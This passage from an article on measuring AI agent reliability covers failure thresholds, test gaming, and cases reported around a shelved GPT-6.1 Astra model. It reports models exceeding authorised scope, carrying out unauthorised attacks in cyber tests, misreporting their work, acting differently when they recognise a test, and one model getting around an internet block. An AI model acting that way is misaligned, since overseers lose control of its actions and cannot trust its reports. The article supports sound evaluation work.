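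The last column is calculated in the same way as the 299 runs needed for a 1% failure rate. An operator who would accept a 20% failure rate on blog posts has little reason to pay for thousands of runs. For the database, no practical test could show that the failure rate is below the threshold, so the operator should reduce the possible damage, for example by keeping backups or requiring a person's approval before any deletion.

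The threshold should apply to the upper end of the confidence interval. If a model issues two wrong refunds in 1,000 runs, its observed failure rate is 0.2%, but the true rate could be as high as 0.63% at 95% confidence. That is above the 0.5% limit, so the result doesn't yet support using the model unchecked.

Expected cost is also too simple for some uses. An operator who could not survive losing the database would want a stricter limit than the formula gives. If one bad item spoils a whole batch, as when a program rejects a file because of a single faulty JSON entry, the threshold should apply to pass^k, with k equal to the batch size.

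### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it said it had shelved the model after internal tests, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. One reason was that the model did not keep to its instructions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, or on telling users what work it had done.

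Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model sometimes continued projects without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had or hadn't done.

The model had improved in other ways. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it was better at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing. The two changes may be connected, because an agent that pushes past obstacles will finish more tasks, but some of those obstacles are limits the user set. A developer who measured only completed tasks would have seen an improvement.

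This makes the case a good illustration of why capability and reliability need separate tests, but it has limits as evidence. The news reports give no failure rates, number of runs or pass mark, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how far the model fell short. The concerns also included deception as well as scope. OpenAI was under pressure at the time over other incidents, including one on 20 September in which a different model, still in training, got around a block on internet access. The decision shows that a developer was willing to withhold a more capable model over this kind of failure, but not what failure rate it would accept.

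OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports the company's claim that the new model's slides, documents and spreadsheets follow users' directions more closely. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a finding from OpenAI's system card that the new model did about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, released in September, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work.

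Honest reporting was one of the two areas where GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short. The finding compares the successor with GPT-6 Astra, so the successor could still be an improvement on the shelved model. For operators, though, the finding means that an agent's own account of its work is poor evidence that it followed the instructions, and testers should check the recorded actions instead.

### Keeping the test honest

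Once a reliability score affects which models people buy or companies release, developers have a reason to train for it. Training on a checker's results can produce a model that passes the check without answering the request. Even without such training, a developer can inflate a score by choosing the highest-scoring of several models.

Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, all with a true pass rate of 90%, and tests each one on the same 500 prompts. The best of the ten will typically score about 92% by chance. If the developer releases that version and publishes its score, the score will be about two points too high, even though no prompts leaked into the training data. To avoid this, the developer can choose the version using one set of prompts and measure its pass rate on a separate set.

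An operator can do the same on a smaller scale by keeping one set of prompts for testing everyday changes and another for final decisions. Both should stay private, and the operator should replace some prompts regularly, because staff will rewrite the system prompt to fix whatever the test reveals. Running the old and new sets on the same model shows whether a lower score comes from harder prompts.

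Public tests also need new questions. Google is running a Kaggle competition until 15 December 2026 to collect some for Humanity's First Exam. New questions should make memorised answers less useful, but if they are harder than the old ones, scores from before and after the change won't be comparable.

Private prompts don't help if a model recognises that it is in a test and behaves differently. According to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. Recognising a test probably matters little for a word count, since the model has no obvious reason to write shorter posts for real users, but it matters more for rules about permission. Prompts taken from real use, with private details removed, are harder to tell apart from ordinary work. The system card for GPT-6 Astra includes such a test, which simulates deployment using OpenAI's own coding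 traffic.

### Why not publish one reliability score?

A single reliability score would let buyers compare models quickly and give developers who now compete on breadth a reason to compete on reliability as well. But a model can be reliable in one setting and unreliable in another that looks similar.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked in opposite orders on two tests of whether models stay within their authorised scope. In OpenAI's test, Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra never did. In simulated cybersecurity tasks run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, as Eastern Eye reports in *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In some runs, Astra continued even after being told that any target not on the list was out of scope. AISI described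 these actions as failures to follow the evaluation's instructions.

Both results could be correct. Both tests ran without the usual safeguards, but they used different tasks, AISI tested Astra before its public release, and the model may have detected that the targets were simulated. Averaging the two failure rates would give 14.6% for Astra and 27.2% for Sol. Astra would then look safer, which would mislead an operator whose work resembles AISI's tasks.

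Choosing weights for a universal score would be another problem. Its designers would have to decide how many missed word counts are as bad as one unauthorised deletion, and a publisher of blog posts would give a different answer from a bank. Developers could also raise the score by improving whatever was easiest to fix. Separate results in a common format would still allow quick comparisons, and each operator could set their own thresholds for the results that matter for their use.

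A single figure works better when the use is narrow. An operator with one product, a fixed set of real requests and a clear definition of failure can reasonably base the decision only on whether the upper limit on the failure rate is below the threshold. That figure applies to one model in one configuration, so the operator would have to measure it again after changing either.
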